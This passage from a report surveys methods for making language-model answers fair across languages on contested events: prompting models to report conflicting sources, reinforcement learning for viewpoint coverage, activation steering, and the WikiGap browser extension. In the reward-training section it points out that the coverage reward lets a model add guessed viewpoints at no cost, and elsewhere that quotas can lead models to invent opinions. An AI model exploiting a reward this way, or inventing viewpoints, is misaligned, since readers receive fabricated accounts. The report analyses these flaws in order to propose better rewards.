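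One method is to instruct the model to list every claim on which the sources disagree and name the source of each version. This is more specific than telling it to be unbiased, which leaves "unbiased" undefined, and an auditor could check whether the model complied. The closest evidence on how well this would work comes from research that Östling and Kurfalı cite, in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look, a rate that would leave about 40% of conflicts unreported.

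### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models give several perspectives without being asked. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes those with an above-average reward more likely. In simplified form, the reward is

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Uniqueness is the share of the answer's perspectives that don't repeat one another, and format adds up to 0.2 for a consistent layout.

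| | Test from the same data as the training | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained but not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On unfamiliar questions, the relative gain from training shrank from 73% to 27%, and the small model no longer outperformed GPT-5.4. When a smaller model was trained without the uniqueness term, its answers kept getting longer but covered no more perspectives. Giving uniqueness and coverage equal weight reduced coverage by about a fifth.

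The reward has no penalty for a distinct perspective that nobody holds. An answer with three of the four accounts of the strike could add a guess at no cost, and if the guess happened to match the residents' account, the reward would rise by 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. A related experiment suggests a remedy. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that rewarding only the coverage of topics made summaries less precise, while rewarding the harmonic mean of coverage and precision gave a better balance. Applied to viewpoints, that reward would be

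2 × coverage × validity / (coverage + validity)

The earlier answer that found the residents' account through ten guesses would score 0.47, and the answer that omitted that account but made no guesses would score 0.86.

For training, Fu and colleagues used moral perspectives on social situations, which a model had written and people had reviewed. Doing the same for contested events would require compiling reference sets of perspectives in every relevant language. If the sets were only in English, training could teach a model to leave out local residents' perspectives.

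### Steering a model's internal activations

Each layer of a language model turns the text into a vector. Activation steering adds another vector to it, which pushes the answer in a chosen direction without retraining the model.

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce political differences between languages. They compared the vectors for opposed political statements to find a direction for political leaning, then rotated each language's vectors to line up with the English ones so that one correction could serve every language. The correction weakens when the model's next-word prediction is uncertain. They report that two small models' average positions on the Political Compass Test moved closer to neutral and differed less between languages, with little loss of text quality.

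Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that using English as the reference may leave an English-centered bias. This matters because, before steering, answers averaged −1.1 in English and −0.03 in Spanish on a scale from −10 to 10, so English was farther from neutral than Spanish. A questionnaire about economic and social attitudes also can't test whether steering changes how a model describes a war.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) had nearly the opposite aim. Manev tried to make Google's Gemma 3 answer English questions the way it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The questions included facts with several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. Manev compared steering against two alternatives, a small trained add-on to the model and a plain instruction to answer from the perspective of people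 who speak the target language.

| Method | Average distance from the target-language answers | Choices that fit the target culture, in a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 32.7% |
| Instruction | 0.43 | 86.0% |
| Steering | 0.46 | 33.3% |
| Trained add-on | 0.47 | 32.7% |

The distances come from the setup with the most reliable results. The instruction did best on both measures and barely affected ordinary facts. Steering was riskier. In one setup, the Spanish vector made answers worse on 234 ordinary subjects and better on only 58.

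Manev concludes that the model often has the other language's answer available but doesn't select it when asked in English. A developer could therefore ask the model to describe the strike as people in each state would, and then compare the accounts. This method could recover only what the model learned in training, and a model that hadn't learned the residents' account might invent a stereotyped one.

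### WikiGap: showing readers what English leaves out

A developer can also leave the text unchanged and show readers what other languages add. *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that does this for English Wikipedia. GPT-4o splits the English article and its French, Russian and Chinese counterparts into single facts. For each foreign fact, an embedding model finds the three most similar English facts, and GPT-4o checks whether the foreign fact follows from any of them. If it doesn't, the extension underlines the nearest English sentence and shows a translation of the foreign fact in a sidebar, along with the fact's language and a link to the original sentence.

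In the user study, 21 people each took two ten-question quizzes, one about a dish using WikiGap and one about a different dish using Wikipedia's ordinary language links. The dishes included paella and Peking duck.

| | With WikiGap | With ordinary links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 91% | 73% |
| Time | 12.4 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 82.5 | 48.2 |

The researchers wrote the quiz from facts that WikiGap displays, so every answer was in its sidebar. They acknowledge that the time saved may be smaller in real use. The gain in accuracy may be smaller too. Eight participants also came from the university course where the project began. The interviews give better evidence of a change in awareness, because several people said they had assumed all editions contain the same information. But two participants came away trusting Wikipedia less, and one of them expected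 to rely more on AI tools that put everything in one place.

If an English article said a strike hit a market and an article in another language said it hit a depot, WikiGap would treat the depot claim as a missing fact, without marking the contradiction. This matters less for articles about food, which rarely include accusations as serious as killing civilians. WikiGap also shows at most ten facts per language. It found 84 facts about Philippine adobo in Chinese that the English article lacked, so each had roughly a 12% chance of appearing.

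### What can come in with the extra sources

**State propaganda.** Reserving places for a language assumes that its documents represent its speakers. In a language such as Belarusian, where government-controlled outlets publish an unusually large share of web pages, the extra places could go to the government. Reserving places for viewpoints instead would count a ministry and twenty outlets that repeat it as one viewpoint. WikiGap's designers add that showing small Wikipedia editions to English readers could make them more attractive to propagandists.

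A mistake in one document may be easier to spot when there are seventy to compare than when there are two. The WikiGap paper illustrates its system with a supposed fact missing from the English article on Peking duck, that the dish became a favorite of Empress Cixi in the 18th century. Cixi was born in 1835, so either the French source article was wrong or the software introduced the error. An English reader would have seen it as something the English article had missed.

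**Lost nuance.** Turkish can mark hearsay with a verb ending, which an English translation may drop. If C worked the same way, "both armies apparently stored weapons in the market" could become a flat statement, making a rumor look like testimony. In the DELTA comparison, translating the retrieved passages into English changed average scores by between −1.7 and +6.2 points, depending on the model. Factual tests like this are unlikely to detect the loss, because a short answer can be correct without the "apparently".

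AutoJourn prompts a model for at least six opinions even if the discussion contains fewer, so the model may invent some. A quota is safer if the model can give fewer viewpoints than requested and must link each one to a passage that states it.

### Which requirements the methods serve

The table matches each method with the requirement of a fair account that it could best serve.

| Method | Requirement | What the tests measured |
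|---|---|---|
| Searching each language | Include the main viewpoints | Matching answers on disputed territories |
| DELTA | State the same facts in every language | Short factual answers |
| LAURA | Include the main viewpoints | Short factual answers |
| AutoJourn | Include the main viewpoints | Variety of opinions, fluency |
| Instructions to report conflicts | Attribute disputed claims | Related tests only |
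| Training for coverage | Include the main viewpoints | Moral and political perspectives |
| Steering | State the same facts in every language | A political questionnaire, facts with several answers |
| WikiGap | Include the main viewpoints, disclose gaps | A quiz about food |

None of these studies shows that a method meets any of the five requirements for a contested event. The table lists no method for weighing accounts by evidence. LAURA comes closest, but it learns which passages lead to an answer that someone has already marked as correct, and doesn't learn to tell twenty independent reports from twenty copies of one report.

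Disclosing gaps should be easier. WikiGap shows readers what the English article lacks, but not which languages it never checked. A system that searches each language separately already has a result count for each, so it could display that it found two documents in language C, or none.
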